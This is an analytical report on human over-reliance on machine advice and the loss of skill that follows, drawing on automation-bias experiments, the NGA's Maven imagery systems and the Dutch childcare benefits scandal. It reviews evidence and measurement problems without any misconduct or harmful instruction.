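# Over-reliance on machine-provided information and the erosion of human decision-making capacity

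## What over-reliance and loss of skill mean, and how they are measured

Hospitals, courts, welfare offices and intelligence agencies hold far more data than their staff have time to read. Software now does much of the first reading and often gives the decision-maker a score, an alert, a classification, a summary or an answer. This report calls such output machine-provided information. Most of it is useful, but some is wrong. People over-rely on it when they follow it although it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject it although it is right. Reliance may also erode skill gradually. Someone who has relied on a machine for years may no longer be able to judge a case without it, and a newcomer may never learn to. The evidence comes from public offices, clinics, cockpits, laboratories and economic models, and it is mixed. Some officials overrule machines often and some almost never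 do, and the studies of skill loss vary a good deal in strength.

### Scarce attention

The underlying argument dates back to *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, in which Herbert Simon (1971) reasoned that information consumes the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared information to rabbits and attention to lettuce. When there are many rabbits, lettuce is scarce, and someone has to decide which rabbits get it.

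*Economics of Information Overload* (Conversable Economist, 2015) reprints extracts arguing that information takes more resources to read than to produce and send, so the price of producing and sending it is a poor guide to the total resources an organisation uses. The extracts also argue that a new computer or department relieves the rest of the organisation only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. Simon thought a management information system should reduce the time a manager spends receiving information, which is a different aim from bringing the manager everything relevant.

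A system that reduces how much a manager has to read must leave things out. She cannot tell whether it left out the right things without reading the full material, which takes the attention the organisation bought the system to save. So in practice, people check a little of the material and trust the system for the rest.

The load also grows unevenly. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give an example from academic publishing. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8%. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide on each paper, rose by only 31.9%, so the average load per area chair rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1.

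In public administration, the pressure tends to come from managers. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes how they expect officials with algorithmic support to decide faster and handle more cases, while the officials remain responsible for the result and must also assess suggestions from a system they may only partly understand. AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own, make this problem worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that they generate plans, actions and text faster than the person supervising them can meaningfully review.

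### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert (an error of omission). In the standard demonstration, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computerised monitoring aid in a simulated flight task with people who had none. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

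In one experiment, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction six times. The gauges and map were always right, so the correct answer was on the screen throughout. The experimenters had told the aided students this and warned them that the aid could err. On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

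The abstract of the journal article states that people without the aid outperformed those with it. This was true by a wide margin on the silent events, but over all 100 events the aided students did better, responding correctly to 88.67 on average, compared with 83.68 for the others, because the aid was right most of the time and helped when it was. The aid therefore introduced a new kind of error but improved the total score, and a reader who hears only one of these results will misjudge the harm done by automation bias.

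The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and no real aircraft was at risk. But experts show the bias too, and training or instructions had not prevented it, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that Gan and Gan summarise. A second experiment in Skitka's report, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, found one measure that helped. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them beforehand followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, against 3.84 after ordinary training. They still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the explanation did not reduce omissions. Adding a second crew member, putting the word "Verify" next to each instruction, and ordering students to verify everything made no measurable difference.

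People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes it as a reaction to seeing an algorithm make mistakes, which can persist even when people see evidence that the algorithm predicts better than humans do. Users who get some control over the output are less prone to it, and in some experiments they knowingly gave up accuracy to have that control.

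Whether people show automation bias or algorithm aversion may depend on the task. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in cockpits, medical diagnosis and fault-finding, where a person could in principle establish the right answer. They have mostly discussed aversion in forecasts of what people will do, such as how students will perform or whether a defendant will be rearrested, which every forecaster, human or machine, often gets wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that time pressure and complexity make people more likely to follow the machine, while having to answer to others for a decision makes them more likely to check it. The difference between tasks is plausible, though it partly reflects which tasks each group of researchers chose to study.

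### Why an acceptance rate proves nothing

The easiest figure for an office to collect is the acceptance rate, the share of all machine recommendations that staff follow. It can be calculated without checking which recommendations were right, so it cannot show whether staff are using the machine well. Suppose a tool is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases. If they overrule it exactly where it is wrong, every final decision is right. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) calculate in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that only 33.3% of the decisions are right if people overrule the tool only where it is right.

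For yes-or-no decisions the full sum is short. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy. Let *u* be the under-reliance rate, the share of right advice that people reject, and *o* the over-reliance rate, the share of wrong advice that they follow. A final decision can come out right in two ways. Either the tool is right and the person follows it, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *u*) of all cases, or the tool is wrong and the person rejects it, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*). (With only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one.) Adding them gives:

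final accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

If a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who accepts all its advice also gets 900 right. A reviewer who catches half of the tool's 100 errors gains 50 correct decisions, but if she also rejects 5% of the right advice, she loses 45 and ends with 905. If she rejects 10% of the right advice, she loses 90 and ends with 860, which is worse than having no reviewer.

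| Reviewer of a tool with 90% accuracy | Right advice rejected (*u*) | Wrong advice followed (*o*) | Acceptance rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Catches half the errors, few false rejections | 5% | 50% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Catches half the errors, more false rejections | 10% | 50% | 86% | 86% |
| Rejects all the wrong advice and nothing else | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
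| Rejects 100 pieces of right advice and nothing else | 11.1% | 100% | 90% | 80% |

The last two reviewers have the same acceptance rate and are 20 points apart. (In the two rows above them acceptance and accuracy coincide, but only because that reviewer catches exactly half the errors.)

A reviewer improves on the tool only when the errors they catch, (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*), outnumber the correct answers they wrongly reject, *au*. If the tool is right 90% of the time and the reviewer catches half its errors, they must reject less than about 5.6% of its right advice. If the tool is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5%. The more accurate the tool, the less right advice a reviewer can reject without making results worse, which is a problem for any policy that relies on human review as a safeguard.

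The formula treats all mistakes as equal, so a missed tumour counts the same as a needless scan. An institution may reasonably accept a lower score to avoid more of the mistakes it considers worst. The formula also requires the right answer for every case, which many institutions never learn. A lender, for example, learns whether the loans it made were repaid, but not whether the ones it refused would have been. Without those answers, institutions can often measure only the rate at which people accept the machine's advice.

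Acceptance rates can rise for bad reasons. In a pilot study by Jakubik and colleagues, 121 people recruited online decided on 12 loan applications with advice that was right for eight. Those who also saw the predicted financial result of each choice tended to follow the advice more often, especially where it was wrong, and to become worse at telling good advice from bad. The findings are preliminary, but a manager who looked only at the acceptance rate would have concluded that showing the predictions helped.

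Even when researchers know the right answers, they measure reliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow AI advice when they should, and found no agreed metric. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so the rates they report are a poor guide to what a radiologist or an experienced caseworker would do.

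Studies disagree about which cases to count as over-reliance. The plain over-reliance rate counts every piece of wrong advice that matches the person's final decision. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the person first answered differently and then switched to the advice. The reason, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, is that reliance can't be inferred when the first answer already matched the advice, because the person may simply have made the same mistake. Suppose a clerk receives 100 pieces of wrong advice. In 60 cases she had already reached the same wrong answer and keeps it, and in 10 of the other 40 she changes her answer to agree with the machine. The plain rate is 70% (70 of 100) and the restricted rate is 25% (10 of 40). The plain rate belongs in the accuracy formula because it reflects how many final decisions are wrong, but the restricted rate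 is better evidence of the machine's influence.

Others compare the advice with what the person would have managed alone. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines over-reliance as trusting an AI that performs worse than the user would have. By that standard, following a mediocre tool can be sensible if the user's own judgement is worse.

### Losing a skill and never gaining one

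All of these rates describe people working with the machine on. They reveal nothing about what the same people could do with it off.

Deskilling is the loss, through disuse, of a skill that a person once had. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, uses "never-skilling" for cases where a person never learns a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which a learner acquires flawed skills that look like real competence. A surgeon who is out of practice can take a refresher course, but a trainee who never learned the skill has nothing to refresh and may not know what is missing.

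Deference is also easy to mistake for lost skill. Gan and Gan distinguish a reviewer who defers to the aid, a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated, and an expert who is still competent but has not been following the current situation. All three let the same error through, so a supervisor could not tell the cause from the error alone. But the expert needs only time to catch up, while the reviewer who has lost competence needs practice. The reviewer who deferred could have spotted the error but did not look, so more practice may do little for them.

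### The ironies of automation

The classic account of how automation erodes skill is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It covers industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they could not work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

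Taking over from an automated system requires both manual and cognitive skills. An experienced operator can change a process setting with few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to the new level. An inexperienced operator repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like a beginner. Knowledge also fades, because people quickly retrieve only what they retrieve often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manual plants, they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Emergencies are the hardest part of the job because they require unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than average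 even though her skills have declined.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than she does.

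She also noted that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, who relied on skills that their successors could not be expected to have. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore require the largest investment in training. She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Some regulators require something similar. Under the rules that Gan and Gan cite, a reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter and pass an operating test every year to keep an active licence.

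Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on knowledge of plants and other people's studies, and does not measure how much skill operators lose or how fast. Her operators also differ from most office workers because they usually find out eventually that a plant is failing, whereas a wrong risk score may never be noticed. Mitchell and colleagues nonetheless extend the argument to people who supervise AI agents. Their paper is also a position paper, and it describes the evidence on agents in particular as emerging.

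### Taking the machine away

To find out whether people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them without the machine. Results with the machine can't show this, because a person may do better with a tool today while learning less from the work. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants did logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available, then alone again. People who never asked for help improved substantially between the first round and the last. Among those who used the AI, scores in the middle round overestimated how well they would later do alone by an average of 0.22 on the study's scale of reward per puzzle. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so those who asked may have differed from the start. The result is good evidence that assisted scores overstate what people can do alone, but weaker evidence that the help held them back.

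An unaided score has to be compared with something, either an earlier baseline or a control group. A baseline measures the same people, or the same department, before they began using the machine. This suits deskilling, where there was a skill to measure, but Gan and Gan warn that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate lost skill from a change in effort, a different mix of cases or a trend that was already under way. A control group continues to work without the machine. This is almost indispensable for measuring failure to acquire skill, because novices have no earlier competence to lose and may improve while using the machine, but by less than they would have without it. The strongest design randomly assigns who gets the tool first, and Gan and Gan propose a randomised rollout of this sort.

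Removing the machine can itself give misleading results. If it is switched off without warning in the middle of a case, people may do badly because they have lost track of the case. A tester will then record deskilling, even though half an hour of catching up would have fixed the problem. The test also doesn't detect deference, because someone who judges well alone may still accept whatever the machine recommends. Detecting deference requires leaving the machine on while it gives wrong advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* describes drills that do this, in which an organisation deliberately worsens the AI's advice and watches whether its staff notice.

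## Satellite imagery at a US intelligence agency: more data than analysts can view

Some organisations can no longer do their work without machines, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). The NGA analyses satellite and aerial images for the US military and government, and makes their maps and charts. It receives far more images than its staff could look at, so software now helps determine which ones analysts open. Some of the agency's reports reach their readers without any person having handled them.

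### Eight million analysts

When Robert Cardillo joined the government in the 1980s, spy satellites took pictures on film. A satellite ejected each finished roll, and an aircraft caught it as it parachuted down. Cardillo, who later became NGA's director, recalled in a talk covered by Federal News Network that an analyst then had to study each image through a microscope and write down what it showed. If nobody did, the image went into the library unexamined.

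*Remarks as prepared for Robert Cardillo* (2017) estimates that it would take eight million analysts to examine by hand the commercial satellite imagery expected over the following 20 years. Federal News Network gives the figure as six million. The agency had about 14,000 employees across all roles.

Planet Labs, one of NGA's suppliers, was reportedly taking 1.5 million pictures a day. At one minute each, viewing a day's pictures would take 25,000 hours, or 3,125 eight-hour shifts. That would occupy more than a fifth of the agency's workforce with pictures from this one supplier. At ten minutes each, the work would need more than twice the whole workforce. Eight million analysts could spend a full shift on those pictures only if each picture took almost 43 hours of work. Cardillo's estimate must therefore assume far more imagery, far longer study of each image, or both, and it is more useful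 as an argument for automation than as a staffing plan.

The volume is still growing, and the agency's current director expects it to more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (Bredenkamp, 2026, *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*).

### From sensor to commander

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find and label objects in drone footage automatically. It has since become two systems. According to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), NGA Maven analyses imagery, while Maven Smart System, built by the contractor Palantir, combines many kinds of military information on one display.

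After a satellite or drone records an image or video, computer-vision models, which learn from images that people have labelled, search it for objects such as vehicles and buildings. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* (GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence) describes software that detects, identifies and characterises objects and passes the results to other military platforms. Each result, called a detection, is in effect a claim that a certain kind of object is in a certain place. The agency receives millions of detections a day.

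An analyst usually comes in after this. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's head of operations, said in June 2026 that analysts first run computer vision to help them choose which images to look at, then work out what the objects mean. Their observations go back into the AI systems to improve later results.

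Maven Smart System can show satellite intelligence alongside readiness reports from friendly units and social media posts. It can flag possible targets, and users can weigh responses and follow the outcome in the same system. Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

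The software's false alarms are much easier to catch than its misses. If it marks a tractor as a missile launcher, the analyst can look at the image and disagree, but if it fails to mark a real launcher, she may never open the image. Even a careful analyst can make this error of omission, because the software has already influenced which images she sees.

Speed makes checking harder. In a speech, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, compared two targeting teams. The team in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had more than 2,000 people, and a team of 20 using both Maven systems had matched or exceeded its performance. The comparison concerns efficiency and does not show how many targets either team got wrong. Whitworth also described an Army ambition for units to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.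 Twenty people sharing those decisions equally would each have 72 seconds per target.

NGA Maven had 20,000 active users in May 2025, more than twice as many as in January of that year. The agency's deputy director testified that it had over 30,000 by March 2026 (Markham, 2026, *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham*). He also said that some military commands had cut the time they needed to detect an object of interest by as much as 80%.

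### Reports that no person has handled

In 2025 NGA began to put a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT", on products that software had made and sent out without human involvement. Whitworth said in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* that commanders, the defence secretary and the president should know when no human was involved so that they can judge the risk and ask questions. The label includes a matrix showing whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product, or both. Software fills it in automatically.

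The label is useful because a reader who knows that nobody has checked a report can ask someone to check it. But as Whitworth described it, the label shows how much of the work a machine did, not how often such work is wrong. NGA addresses reliability separately by accrediting AI models against common standards. It had accredited two by May 2025, including one that NGA Maven uses. Whitworth also said that a human may still need to double-check the model for targeting, warnings and safety of navigation.

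### The position in late 2026

Maven has since become much harder for the military to do without. In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven Smart System become a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. He also moved its oversight from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office. The consequences for NGA Maven were less clear, though Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, said in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that in theory nothing would change. A former senior defence official said the military could now, in theory, start directing attacks from Maven Smart System instead of using it to suggest targets for people to review.

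Older ways of working are also disappearing. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September that Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate IT systems, according to Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October, having already replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Terrill adds that defence officials credit Maven with helping them identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every three minutes. NGA is seeking commercial AI to detect changes worldwide for its basic maps, according to *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions* (Vance, 2026).

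Outsiders have little evidence of how good the analysis is. According to DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024), the inspectors general of the Pentagon and NGA set out to assess how effectively NGA had integrated Maven. Their final report is secret, and so is the one open recommendation listed in the public entry for Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*.

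### Do people defer to military AI?

In 2003, misplaced reliance on an older system, the Patriot missile battery, contributed to two accidents in which Patriots shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which cites a British Ministry of Defence accident summary among its sources, attributes the accidents to a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made matters worse, so the fault lay partly with the organisation's routine as well as with the operators.

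Their own experiment tested individuals: 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, who had to tell from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten rounds of seven or ten seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right, so an adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the rest.

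Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing an AI as extensively tested raised the rate by about 1.7 percentage points after adjustment for other factors, mainly among people who already trusted AI more than average. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. People with a perfect practice score switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

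Horowitz and Kahn interpret the rise and fall as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. That may be right, but the switching rate counts changes to right and wrong answers alike, so it measures influence rather than over-reliance. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice round, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser who was supposed to know more.

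In a follow-up with people closer to the job, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, and looked at right and wrong advice separately.

| | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
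| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer, extensively tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, easier rounds (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

(The paper's summary statistics give higher overall switching rates, 23% for the public and 14% for cadets. The gap between the groups is similar, so it is a safer guide than the levels.)

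Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser was well tested, while the public hardly reacted to that information. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference to either group. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to testing is sensible in general, but here the description did not predict accuracy, so it gave the cadets no advantage. These findings also suggest a limit to NGA's label, which identifies machine work but, as publicly described, does not give test results.

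The last row is the best evidence on over-reliance. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer, yet cadets still switched to wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time. That is less than half the public's rate, which is encouraging for the military, but the reason is uncertain. Cadets were much better at the task, although the difference in switching rates remained after adjustment for practice scores. They had also volunteered, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues think training helped but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

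They also report that the two groups were equally prone to algorithm aversion, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. This finding is weaker than it looks, because the number of trials is about what we would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice, including rounds where the advice matched the participant's first answer. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had already given that answer and had nothing to change.

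Neither experiment tested errors of omission, which were common in Skitka's flight simulation. Participants always had an aircraft in front of them and gave their own answer before receiving any advice. An NGA analyst often starts with images that software has helped select, so the experiments provide little evidence about objects she never sees.

### Unviewed images and baseline knowledge

NGA defends automation by arguing that an image is useless if nobody looks at it. If software misses an object in an image that no analyst would have viewed, the agency is no worse off, and any object it finds is a gain. This argument is persuasive for searches over huge areas but weaker for places that analysts already watched closely, such as a known missile base, because the software may replace an analyst who was looking. ASPEN, NGA's modernisation programme for analysis, is meant to automate parts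 of both kinds of work.

The objection is that analysts need to see plenty of ordinary images to recognise an unusual one. Someone who has looked at the same port every week for years knows how many ships are normally there and may notice when the software's count is wrong. A new analyst who mostly sees what the software has flagged may never learn what is normal. Markham told Congress that automated tools now do about 30% of basic analytic work, freeing people for harder problems. But beginners also learn by doing basic work, so automating it could reduce their training.

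Whitworth's answer was that experienced people would act as "coaches and mentors" to the models. Some of them had served for more than 40 years, and so had learned the work when only a person could read an image. Bainbridge's warning about the first generation of plant operators applies here, since the analysts who replace these veterans may not have the same knowledge to pass on. Bredenkamp says the agency is hiring and training people for AI-enabled work, but that training may not include practice in reading images unaided. The objection is an inference from how people learn rather than a measurement of NGA's analysts, who still study images and correct the models.

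The agency could protect this knowledge and keep most of the benefit of automation by having analysts view a small sample of pictures without the software's marks. Viewing one in every thousand of Planet Labs' 1.5 million daily pictures, at a minute each, would take 25 hours, or about three shifts. If the pictures came from the places each analyst covers, they would provide practice with ordinary scenes and some measure of what the software misses, though very rare objects would need a larger or more targeted sample. In their public testimony, Markham and Bredenkamp gave figures for data volume, users or speed, but not for the rate of missed objects.

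## Dutch civil servants and the childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority faced the NGA's problem on a smaller scale. About 583,000 households received childcare benefit, and staff could check only a small part of the applications. From 2013, a computer model helped choose which ones. Officials wrongly treated some parents as fraudsters and demanded large sums back, and the Dutch government resigned over this in January 2021. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call it a textbook example of algorithmic bias meeting human bias. The official inquiries support part of that description. The model treated non-Dutch applicants as riskier, but people decided every case it selected, and they seem to have been about as harsh with families it had not selected.

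### How the model selected applications

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the model in detail in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), its report on the use of applicants' nationality. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model then rated new applications, and changes to existing ones, on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare location. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the closer its risk score came to the maximum of 1. No single indicator was enough to produce a high score.

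Each month, before paying out, the office sent the highest-scoring applications to staff for manual review. It said that in principle it reviewed everything above 0.8 and then the highest of the rest. The data protection authority also heard that staff received the 100 riskiest applications, but that cannot have been the rule throughout. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office's own study of the reviews' effects, counts about 26,000 childcare applications selected between April 2013 and November 2019, or some 330 a month. The office also used the model to select 67,000 rent benefit applications.

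A reviewer compared the application with the legal requirements. She could check the data herself, phone the applicant, or write to ask for evidence. During the review, a new applicant had to wait for payment, while a family that had reported a change kept receiving its old amount. The reviewer then approved, changed or stopped the benefit.

The system did not show reviewers which indicators had raised an application's risk score. If the cause was a long distance between home and childcare, one question to the parent might have resolved the concern, but reviewers did not know to ask it. They knew only that the system had selected the application as one of the month's riskiest. They might have taken that as a sign that something was wrong, though neither report measured whether they did.

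One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch, and not being Dutch raised the score. Documents show that the indicator was in use from March 2016 to October 2018, but the tax authority said it had used it since 2013. The office dropped it after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors. Nationality does matter for entitlement, because a foreign applicant must be living in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it also raised the scores of foreigners who were entitled to the benefit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its violations in the affair, according to the trade publication Nextens.

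The selection was still not neutral after the indicator was dropped. A 2022 analysis found that another indicator, based on age and citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

The model counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality simply as Dutch. But staff who investigated organised fraud, often around childcare agencies, looked up the nationalities of the parents involved, including second nationalities. In two investigations they requested data on all applicants of a particular nationality. They sometimes added the model's risk scores to a file, but the tax authority said that the model was not used to choose these investigations. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality discriminatory too. An account in which an algorithm singled out dual nationals therefore confuses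 the model's risk scoring with database searches run by staff. It is unknown whether the staff discriminated deliberately. The parliamentary committee that reported on the affair in 2024 told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in written answers that it had not investigated intentions.

### Harm from the model and harm from the rules

The tax authority paid childcare benefit before checking the claim and recovered any overpayment, usually long afterwards, so an error could leave a family with a large debt. From 2011, politicians pushed the office to concentrate on fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal group registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Parents had to repay thousands of euros, sometimes tens of thousands. In a 2024 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the inquiry committee spoke of letters demanding €125,000 at short notice.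 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite reports of bankruptcies, mental illness and broken families. An earlier parliamentary inquiry had concluded in 2020 that the way officials ran the scheme violated basic principles of the rule of law, according to the Dutch cabinet's response to the later inquiry.

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* compares 600 childcare applications that the model had selected with 600 that the office had selected because the benefit was large. This comparison is one way to separate the model's role from other factors.

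| Childcare applications, 600 in each group | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Office wrote to ask for information | 448 | 499 |
| Applicant did not reply in full | 221 | 197 |
| Office then sent a reminder | 71 (32%) | 14 (7%) |
| Office phoned the applicant or a third party | 96 | 77 |
| Reviewer marked the applicant for manual review of all later changes | 233 | 186 |
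| Office entered the applicant in a fraud register within a year | 17 | 24 |
| State later recognised the applicant as a victim (of 500) | 146 | 145 |

(The last row leaves out 100 people in each group whom the researchers included because they were recognised victims.)

The model's group fared worse only in being marked for later review, which rarely led to a new demand for evidence. On the other measures, the groups fared similarly or the model's group did slightly better. The shares of recognised victims are almost identical, at 29%.

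The office's reminder procedures harmed applicants regardless of what had led it to their files. By law, the office had to send a reminder and let the deadline in it pass before stopping a benefit. In some of its processes, it stopped the benefit when it sent the reminder. The sample includes 100 childcare cases in which the model selected the application and the office stopped the benefit. The office asked 92 of these applicants for information. Of the 88 who did not reply in full, six got a reminder.

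Officials could also label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could rule out a payment plan. They gave this label in 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases that the model selected (12%), compared with 0.9% of the rent cases. During some periods, any debt above a certain amount led directly to the label. The study has no matching figures for families selected in other ways.

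The study has several weaknesses. The office's own staff reviewed the files, although two outside professors checked the design and results. They recorded which steps the office took, not whether its decisions were correct. They also drew 100 cases for each outcome, such as a stopped or reduced benefit, from both groups. This gave the two groups the same mix of outcomes, so comparing them cannot show whether selection by the model made a cut more likely. The researchers found no mention of nationality in any file and concluded that it had played no role in the reviews. But the data protection authority found that staff saw an applicant's nationality when assessing a case, and an official influenced by it would be unlikely to have written that down.

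On this evidence, the model did harm mainly by exposing some people, particularly non-Dutch applicants, to a harsh system more often than others. The rules and their management then caused most of the damage. Of the more than 80,000 people whom the model selected for either benefit, the state has recognised about 5,500 (7%) as victims, some of whom might have become victims without the model.

Reviewers cut or stopped 60% to 70% of the benefits the model selected, but this rate alone doesn't show whether they over-relied on it. The model only indicated which applications to check. A high rate of cuts could mean that it was good at finding errors, that reviewers treated selection as proof, or that parents missed a deadline. As with any acceptance rate, telling these explanations apart requires knowing the right answers. Reviewers certainly made mistakes. In the childcare sample, the office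 granted 46 of 67 objections and requests for revision from the model's group, and 51 of 81 from the other group. Had the office mixed in some randomly chosen applications without telling reviewers which were which, it could have learned how well the model worked and whether selection itself made reviewers harsher.

### Choosing which teacher to let go

To test whether people defer to an algorithm, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave them the same advice from different sources in three online experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined that they sat on a secondary school's board, which had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep two. They had to choose whose contract not to renew. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens make such decisions.

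Participants saw a table showing, for each teacher, a personnel officer's short written evaluation, which was positive, mixed or negative, and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well the teacher would perform. The three scores were always 4, 6 and 8, and the teacher with a 4 never had the negative evaluation, so participants had to choose between the score and the evaluation. At random, half were told that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores and half that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The scenario was based on Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher with a good record who lost her job because of an algorithm's score.

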